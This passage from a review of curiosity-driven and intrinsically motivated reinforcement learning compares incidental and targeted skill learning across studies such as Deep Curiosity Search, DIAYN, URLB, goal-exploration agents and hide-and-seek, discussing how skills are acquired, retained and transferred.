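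Every method failed in the largest world, which had 12 rooms. C-BET's exploration policy had sometimes reached the goal there on its own, but Parisi and colleagues found that the untrained network's random outputs interfered with it. An agent may therefore fail to carry out a skill even when the weights that encode it are frozen.

### Reusing what a curious planner learned

In *Flexible and Efficient Long-Range Planning Through Curious Exploration*, Curtis, Xin and colleagues (2020) tested transfer with a planner for a simulated robot arm. The planner tries sequences of actions in a simulator and continues from the most novel results. A network learns to propose actions that lead to novel results. Reaching the goal ends the search but earns the network no reward.

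Curtis and colleagues reused networks from earlier searches on three tasks, with six runs per condition. The tasks were stacking three blocks, stacking five, and pushing an object out of the arm's reach, for which the arm may have to build a ramp. Reusing a network greatly reduced the number of actions the planner had to try, except on the three-block task, which the planner solved so quickly that the networks had little time to learn. After learning to stack, the planner tried stacking more often at the start of a new task, which also helped it build ramps.

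The arm already had built-in actions for picking up a block and putting it down. The network had learned which of these to try, so the experiment shows transfer of a useful preference rather than a motor skill. Reusing only the network that measured novelty helped slightly on the same task but had little effect on a different one, and sometimes made performance worse.

### Atari agents that also earned points

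Stanton and Clune brought intra-life novelty to reinforcement learning in *Deep Curiosity Search*. They divided the screen of each Atari game into a grid and gave the agent an exploration reward of 1 the first time it touched each tile in an episode.

The researchers renewed the reward in every game partly because they expected a reward that only shrinks over training to cause forgetting. Suppose an agent explores a hallway with a locked door until exploring it earns no more reward, and then finds the key elsewhere. The agent has no reason to go back, so it may never learn to open the door. If exploring the hallway earns a reward again in every game, the agent can still discover that fetching the key first leads to more new places.

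In Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player must climb ladders, avoid enemies and collect keys, agents trained with an exploration reward scored a median of 3,500 points over 25 runs. The best agent explored 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. The same learning method scored almost nothing without the exploration reward.

These scores are weak evidence about skills learned through curiosity alone, because the agents also earned a reward for the game's own points. The formula for Montezuma's Revenge was

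reward = 0.25 · game reward + 0.75 · exploration reward

Stanton and Clune capped the game reward at 1 per step, so scoring points could add at most 0.25, a third of what a new tile added. The agents may therefore have learned most of their skills from exploring. But Stanton and Clune never removed the game reward, only the exploration reward and the map of visited tiles. We therefore know that the agents needed the exploration reward to do well, but not whether it would have been enough by itself. The game also rewards some of the skills that exploring requires, since an agent has already earned 400 points by the time it leaves the first room.

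The result in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, is more surprising. An agent can touch nearly every tile within 700 frames, yet the exploration reward almost doubled the median score, from 1,791 to 3,443. Learning to reach every part of the screen may have helped the agents dodge enemies and surface for air, but Stanton and Clune say this still needs to be tested. They measured skill acquisition, through game scores and floor covered, but did not test retention or transfer to another game.

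### People and curious agents in the same game

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) compared people with artificial agents in Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game. Players collect materials, build tools, find food and fight off attackers. Many *achievements* depend on earlier ones. For example, a player needs enough wood to build a crafting table.

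Lidayan and colleagues analysed the play of 24 adults and 26 children, who each played for up to 20 minutes. The researchers explained the buttons but gave no goal and showed no score. Two types of agent learned from curiosity alone for a million steps, with 13 runs of each type. One earned rewards for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar situations, and the other for visiting the widest possible variety of situations. A third type earned rewards for achievements and for staying healthy.

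Adults did better than both types of curious agent on all five measures, which included the share of the map they visited and the number of achievements they reached. The agents needed more than 100 times as many steps to reach a similar level. Agents rewarded for achievements also beat the curious agents on most measures and matched the adults on the average number of achievements per game.

The comparison doesn't show that people have a better form of curiosity, because the adults started with more knowledge. More than half had played Minecraft before, and most of the others presumably knew that axes cut wood, whereas the agents started with random weights. A fairer comparison would use a game whose rules contradict everyday knowledge, so that the adults would have to learn them too.

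The study measured whether agents acquired skills. Three of its scores count an achievement if a player reached it in at least one game, so an agent that made a pickaxe early and never again would get the same credit as one that made it every time. Tracking each achievement separately through the million steps would show whether curious agents stop using skills as the reward for them fades.

### Recent work with doors, drawers and buttons

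*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) compares a new way to train agents before they have a task with several older ones, including prediction-error curiosity. The agents have to navigate a room. The study samples 50 trajectories from policies saved at the start of training, twice during it and at the end. Like Groth's snapshots, these show how an agent's behaviour changes without outside reward. To measure transfer, the study also compares how fast agents learn a later task when they start from different pretrained policies. However, navigating the room doesn't require the agents to operate anything in it.

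Robot learning experiments commonly use doors, drawers and buttons, but they often reward the robot directly for manipulating them. In the tasks used in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a simulated robot earns a reward for approaching a button and pressing it, or for gripping a door and opening it further. When a robot learns a skill this way, we can't tell whether it would have learned it through curiosity.

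*Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drawer task that would suit such a test better. A robot faces a stack of plastic drawers with small handles and earns a reward only for fully opening the second one, though it can open the others too. The robot also learns from ten demonstrations by a human operator, so it doesn't have to discover the skill by itself.

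An experimenter could test retention in a robot trained on curiosity alone by using the same stack without the demonstrations and the drawer reward. Once the robot could open the drawers, the experimenter would lock them, continue the curiosity training with other objects on the table, then unlock the drawers and time how long the robot takes to relearn to open them. Drawers with differently shaped handles would test transfer.

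## Incidental and targeted skill learning compared

A curiosity reward can depend on what an agent knows or on what it can do. A *knowledge-based* signal rewards the agent when something happens that it failed to predict. A *competence-based* signal rewards it for reaching a goal that it can't yet reach reliably, or for getting better at reaching it. A robot arm that unexpectedly knocks over a cup would earn a knowledge-based reward, but it would earn a competence-based reward only if knocking over the cup was its goal. Knowledge-based signals therefore lead to incidental learning, and competence-based signals lead to targeted learning.

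### Choosing what to practise

In *Which is the best intrinsic motivation signal for learning multiple skills?* (2013), Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli compared the two kinds of signal on a simulated two-joint arm. The arm could try to touch eight objects. Two were easy and took fewer than 2,000 trials to learn, two were difficult and took more than 20,000, and four were out of reach. Each object had its own small learner, called an *expert*, which received a reward of 1 for touching that object. On every trial, a selector chose one expert to practise.

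The conditions differed mainly in the selector's reward. The arm, the objects, the experts and their learning rule stayed the same, and every condition had 400,000 trials. A few of the selector's settings also differed slightly between types of signal.

Under the knowledge-based signal, the selector received more reward when the arm's next position was harder to predict. The most successful competence-based signal used a predictor whose only input was the object the arm was about to reach for. The predictor estimated the probability *P* of success, and the selector received 1 − *P* if the arm touched the object and nothing if it failed, so an object out of reach never produced a reward. A success gave a reward of 0.9 when *P* was 0.1, but only 0.05 once *P* had risen to 0.95.

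With this competence-based signal, the arm reached an average success rate of 95 per cent on the four learnable objects after about 130,000 trials. With the knowledge-based signal, it had reached only 91 per cent after all 400,000 trials. Choosing experts at random did slightly better, at 93 per cent. The knowledge-based selector also ended up choosing almost at random, because the arm could move in unpredicted ways whichever object it was trying to touch. As a result, about half of its practice went to objects the arm could never reach.

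Not every competence-based signal worked well. Two of the predictors raised their estimates of success so slowly that the selector kept choosing the easy objects after the arm had mastered them, and the arm never reached 95 per cent. Two others raised their estimates too soon, so the selector chose the difficult objects less often before the arm had mastered them, although the arm did eventually reach the target. Santucci and colleagues concluded that the signal has to follow the arm's actual ability closely. The same predictor performed best when they rewarded a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, which avoids endless practice of a task whose outcome is partly random.

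The advantage was mainly speed, and it probably depended on the four impossible objects, since random practice wastes less time when every task is learnable. Direct rewards also helped the knowledge-based signal. Every expert earned one for touching its own object in all conditions, so the signal was needed only to divide up the practice. In an earlier study by the same group, a learner that received the knowledge-based signal directly kept exploring without learning any skill.

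Each skill had its own expert, so practising one couldn't damage another, and the experiment did not test retention. In a network with shared weights, the competence-based and knowledge-based signals might behave differently after a skill was lost. Baldassarre notes that most intrinsic motivations disappear for good once an agent has learned what they are directed at, unless it forgets. Suppose that *P* is 0.95 for an object and later training ruins the skill. If each failure lowers *P* by a tenth of its value, it falls to about 0.33 after ten failures, and the next success earns a reward of about 0.67. The competence-based signal would then reward practising the object again, though it can recover only if the agent happens to try the object. A knowledge-based predictor might still predict the effect of every movement exactly, and would then offer no reward for relearning.

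### Agents that set their own goals

The arm in that experiment had a fixed list of eight tasks. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) gave its agents a much larger choice. In one environment, a simulated arm with a gripper can pick up a magnet-tipped stick and use it to move a toy that the arm can't reach, but the agent isn't told that the stick is a tool.

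In each round, the agent chooses an object and then a random goal for it, such as moving the tip of the stick to a particular place. It searches its memory for the earlier movement that brought the object closest to that place, varies the movement slightly and carries it out. It then stores what happened to every object, including those it wasn't trying to move. If it tries to push something to the right but pushes it to the left, it has still stored a movement for pushing left.

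To measure its progress, the agent uses the best movement it knows, without variation, in one round out of five. It compares how close the object gets to the goal with how close it got in the attempt at the most similar earlier goal. The agent practices more with objects on which it makes more progress, but still picks an object at random one time in five. It soon ignores objects that never move and mostly ignores those that move by themselves.

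Tool use develops because the agent, while practising with one object, sometimes moves another incidentally and then makes moving that object a target. Random movements almost never touched the magnetic stick. When the agent was practising hand positions, about 1.5 per cent of its movements also moved the stick. Once it could set goals for the stick, it moved the stick in about 93 per cent of the rounds with those goals, and also moved the toy in about one in a thousand.

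Forestier and colleagues compared these agents with three others. One made random movements, one set goals only for the object that a person most wanted it to control, and one practised the objects in an order designed by a person. Within each environment, all the agents used the same kind of movement controller. The table shows median results at the end of the runs. Percentages are the share of possible positions or arrangements that an agent produced.

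| Object | Random movements | Goals for the final object only | Agent's own choice | Order set by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic stick | 0% | 0% | 61% | 67% |
| Magnetic toy | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Blocks in a Minecraft world | 3% | 3% | 84% | 100% |
| Cart behind the blocks (number of outcomes) | 0 | 0 | 360 | 787 |
| Ball moved by a real robot | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

In the Minecraft world, the agent has to find a pickaxe and break blocks to get to the cart. The blocks have 32 possible arrangements, so the 3 per cent for random movements is only the starting arrangement. The real robot has to push a joystick that controls a second, smaller robot, which can then push the ball.

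Agents that practised only with the final object did no better than those that moved at random. Until an agent moves the toy once, all its attempts fail equally, so it has nothing to improve on. Oudeyer (2018) likewise notes in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that if an engineer rewarded the real robot only for moving the ball, almost every sequence of motor commands would earn zero reward. The robot that chose its own goals learned to move the ball within a few hours.

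This is evidence against targeting only the last skill in a chain, not against targeted learning in general. When a person who knew the chain set its steps in the right order, the results were about as good as when the agents made their own choices, and better in Minecraft. On the real robot, the agents' own choices led to significantly better results for one of the joysticks and for making sounds with the ball.

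Forestier and colleagues also tested whether the Minecraft agents could move the cart to each of 1,000 target positions on request. The median agent reached 17 per cent of them after training in the order set by a person, 11 per cent after choosing objects by progress, and 9 per cent after choosing objects at random. Agents that had practised only with the cart reached none. The 11 per cent result did not differ significantly from the 17 per cent or the 9 per cent.

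The designers did not have to name tool use as a skill, but they did tell these agents which readings belonged to which object, so the agents could set goals for the stick alone. Other agents had to set a single goal for all the objects at once, such as one toy to the left and another to the right. These other agents covered only 11 per cent of the stick's positions and never moved the toy. They also varied their movements less carefully, so the combined goals may not explain the whole difference.

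### Skills that only have to differ from each other

DIAYN, the method of labelled skills from *Diversity is All You Need*, doesn't need a list of objects. Its full objective adds a term for random actions to the mutual information between skills and states:

H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z]

where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, *Z* for the skill label, *S* for the state and *A* for the action. The first term is largest when all labels are equally likely, which the method ensures by drawing them at random. The second becomes smaller when an observer can tell from the state which label the agent is following. The third is larger when the agent acts more randomly under a given label. An agent can act randomly and still be recognizable only if its skills lead to states well away from each other.

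At the start of an episode, the method draws a label *z*, and the agent follows it until the episode ends. A second network, the *discriminator*, looks at each state and estimates the probability q(z | s) that the agent is following that label. The agent's reward is

reward = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing the label. With ten labels, p(z) is 0.1. If the discriminator gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the agent earns ln 8, or about 2.08. If the discriminator can only guess, the agent earns zero. Training then adjusts the agent to earn more of this reward and the discriminator to guess better, so both networks work towards the same end.

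A simulated two-legged "cheetah" trained this way learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curves, though never in a straight line. The reward has no term for running or jumping, so these skills are incidental.

To test whether the skills were useful, the study took the one that happened to earn the most reward on a standard task and trained it further with that reward. Agents that started from such a skill learned faster than agents with the same network design and random starting weights, on all three simulated bodies tested. But the comparison left out the earlier training without reward, on the assumption that this training uses few resources or that many later tasks will benefit from it.

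In another test, the ant had to visit five points in a fixed order and earned a reward only on reaching each one. One version made the skill learning slightly more targeted by showing the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass, so the skills had to differ in where they took the ant. Agents that could choose among these skills did better than agents with skills from the general method. Someone had to know that position would matter, but didn't have to specify any particular movement.

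DIAYN also keeps practising all its skills, because it draws their labels with equal probability throughout training. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned which labels to draw and soon drew only a handful, so the other skills received no more training. Unlike a skill learned from prediction errors, a DIAYN skill doesn't lose its reward when it becomes familiar. However, the reward does more to keep skills distinct from one another than to preserve any particular skill. If the behaviour under one label changed from running to flipping, the agent would earn just as much, provided no other label produced flips.

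### A common test for training without reward

*URLB* (Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark; Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) compared eight methods of reward-free training on twelve tasks for three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm. An agent practises with one body for up to 2 million steps without task reward, then trains on a task for 100,000 steps. The eight methods used the same underlying learning algorithm and differed only in the reward that the agent generated for itself.

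A score of 100 per cent meant matching an agent trained on the task itself, with its reward, for 2 million steps. The best reward-free methods scored between 40 and 70 per cent. When agents received exact positions and speeds, earlier practice often helped little. Agents that started with random weights and trained on the task for 100,000 steps did about as well as those using most of the methods. Practice helped more when agents had to learn from images, probably because it taught them to interpret them.

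Laskin and colleagues sorted the methods into three families:

| Family | What the agent earned a reward for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | Prediction errors or uncertain predictions | One of these methods, the prediction-error curiosity used in Super Mario Bros., did best from images |
| Data-based | Visiting a wide variety of states | Two of these methods did best from exact positions and speeds |
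| Competence-based | Skills that an observer can tell apart, as in DIAYN | None had the best average on any task |

"Competence-based" covers two different things, which may explain why this result differs from that of the arm with eight objects, where a competence-based signal did best. The arm's signal rewarded it for mastering the same tasks that its final test used. The labelled skills in URLB only had to differ from each other, and they might have had little to do with the later task. Laskin and colleagues also trained every method further in the same simple way, starting from the practised weights, and suggest that methods with labelled skills may need a better way to use those skills.

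Laskin and colleagues tested agents after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps of practice without reward. In 9 of 18 comparisons, more practice either failed to improve later performance or made it worse. The agents may have lost useful behaviour along the way, in which case saved policy snapshots would help, or they may have become harder to retrain. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't test separate skills during practice.

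A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported nearly optimal performance from images, using agents that learn a model of their environment. The low scores of 2021 therefore reflected the methods of the time rather than a limit on reward-free practice. The paper also notes that the environment in URLB is almost identical during practice and testing, which makes it easier for a model learned during practice to help in testing. But practice still helped when the researchers changed the environment's appearance and disturbed its physics.

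Studies from 2026, including the work on occupancy coverage described earlier, still use this two-phase design.

### When evolution chooses the reward

Targeted learning needs a source for its targets, and evolution can be one. In 2010, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg studied this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, using simulated agents in a small grid world with two boxes that could contain food. An agent's fitness depended on how often it ate during its life, but it learned from a separate reward function. The researchers tried many reward functions with the same learning method and looked for the one that produced the fittest agents.

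In one version, the boxes contained food only in the second half of an agent's life. The best reward function rewarded agents for opening boxes from the start. By the time food appeared, these agents knew how to open the boxes, and they ate more than agents rewarded only for eating.

Opening a box therefore improved fitness indirectly and was rewarded directly within the agent's life, so an incidental skill had become a targeted one. The same could happen in the door mazes if the robots learned during their lives and evolution could change the rewards they learned from. Comparison with the tiles-only control showed little benefit from adding a point for each door, but those robots inherited their skills rather than learning them. Robots that had to learn might gain more from a reward that arrives as soon as a door opens, especially if they could reach the floor behind it only much later.

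An inherited reward of this kind could also preserve a skill through a long period without food, because the agent would still receive reward for practising it. But evolution can select such a reward only if opening boxes led to food in earlier generations, so it can't prepare an agent for a skill that has never been useful.

### Hide-and-seek agents on new tasks

Competition can also produce skills that are not directly rewarded. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned a reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. The agents learned to build shelters from movable boxes and to use ramps to climb over walls.

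Baker and colleagues then trained these agents on five new tasks and compared them with two other groups that had the same networks and tasks. One group had practised under a curiosity reward for reaching rarely visited states, and the other had no earlier training. The hide-and-seek agents did better than both groups on three tasks, which involved locking boxes in place or moving them to marked positions. They did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents on a task that required remembering and counting objects. On the last task, building a shelter around an object, they learned more slowly than the other groups but reached the same final level.

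The last result is surprising, since these agents had already built shelters. Baker and colleagues suggest that the skills were entangled with the rest of what the agents had learned, which made them hard to adapt. An agent may build a shelter only in response to approaching seekers. The experiment compares two sources of incidental skills but has no group that practised moving and locking boxes for a direct reward, so it can't show whether targeted practice would have made the skills easier to reuse.

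### Keeping a skill on purpose

A learner can protect an old skill by changing only what comes after it. When the goal was to move the stick, Forestier's agents repeated an earlier movement unchanged until the stick had begun to move, then varied the rest, so they still picked up the stick in most attempts. When Forestier and colleagues let the agents vary the whole movement, the share of attempts that moved the stick fell from 95 to 7 per cent by the end of the runs. Median coverage of the stick's positions fell from 62 to 13 per cent.

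PowerPlay, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2011, applies a stricter rule to an entire problem solver. It searches for a new task together with a change to the solver. It accepts the change only if the changed solver can do the new task, which the old one couldn't, and can still do all the earlier tasks. Each skill therefore continues to be tested even after it stops being useful for anything else.

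The rule requires more testing as the number of skills grows. A solver that learns 1,000 tasks and repeats every old test before accepting each new one needs 499,500 repeat tests, even if every proposed change succeeds the first time, and rejected changes add more. A solver made of separate parts can skip many of these tests if it can identify which tasks depend on the part that changed. The guarantee also covers only the tested cases, so a robot that passes on one red door might have become worse at opening others.

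Agents based on language models can store skills outside the network. *SkillWeaver* (2025) describes agents that explore a website, propose skills to practise there, and save the successful ones as short programs. These programs raised the agents' success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, by a relative 31.8 per cent, which would take a rate of 20 per cent to about 26. Weaker agents also gained from programs that stronger agents had written, a form of transfer that needs no further training.

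Skills saved in a library aren't always useful. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents without written skills, with skills prepared by people, and with skills the agents wrote themselves before starting. The skills prepared by people raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, but the agents' own skills didn't help on average. The SkillWeaver agents had practised and tested their skills first, which may explain why theirs helped. Further training can't degrade saved programs, but they can stop working when a website changes, and the agent still has to find the right one.

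### What naming a skill costs

To target a skill, somebody has to know that it exists and be able to measure it. Santucci and colleagues call the fixed list of tasks in their experiment a strong limitation. Rewarding the wrong part of a chain can also be useless, as it was for the agents that practised only with the cart. A person could fix this by naming every step, but only if they already knew that the pickaxe breaks the blocks and that the cart is behind them.

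Incidental learning doesn't require this knowledge, but it may never produce the skill that somebody later needs. *Diversity is All You Need* tested whether the cheetah's learned skills could reproduce four movements shown by an expert. They matched three, but not the fourth, a handstand. Training with more labels might have produced a handstand, but the reward would not have favoured it over other unusual poses.

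Naming an incidental skill makes it possible to practise and test it. In goal exploration, the agent names the skill as soon as the stick moves, because it already has a way to describe goals for the stick. Curiosity training without such goals doesn't include this test. Policy snapshots would also keep the skill, but somebody would have to find it among them.

Training that doesn't target particular skills can also produce unwanted ones. Laskin and colleagues warn that robots trained without a task reward may learn behaviour that conflicts with what people want, and could damage themselves or their surroundings. They suggest restricting exploration to what people find acceptable. Someone would then still have to specify what the robot must not learn to do, though not which skills it should learn.
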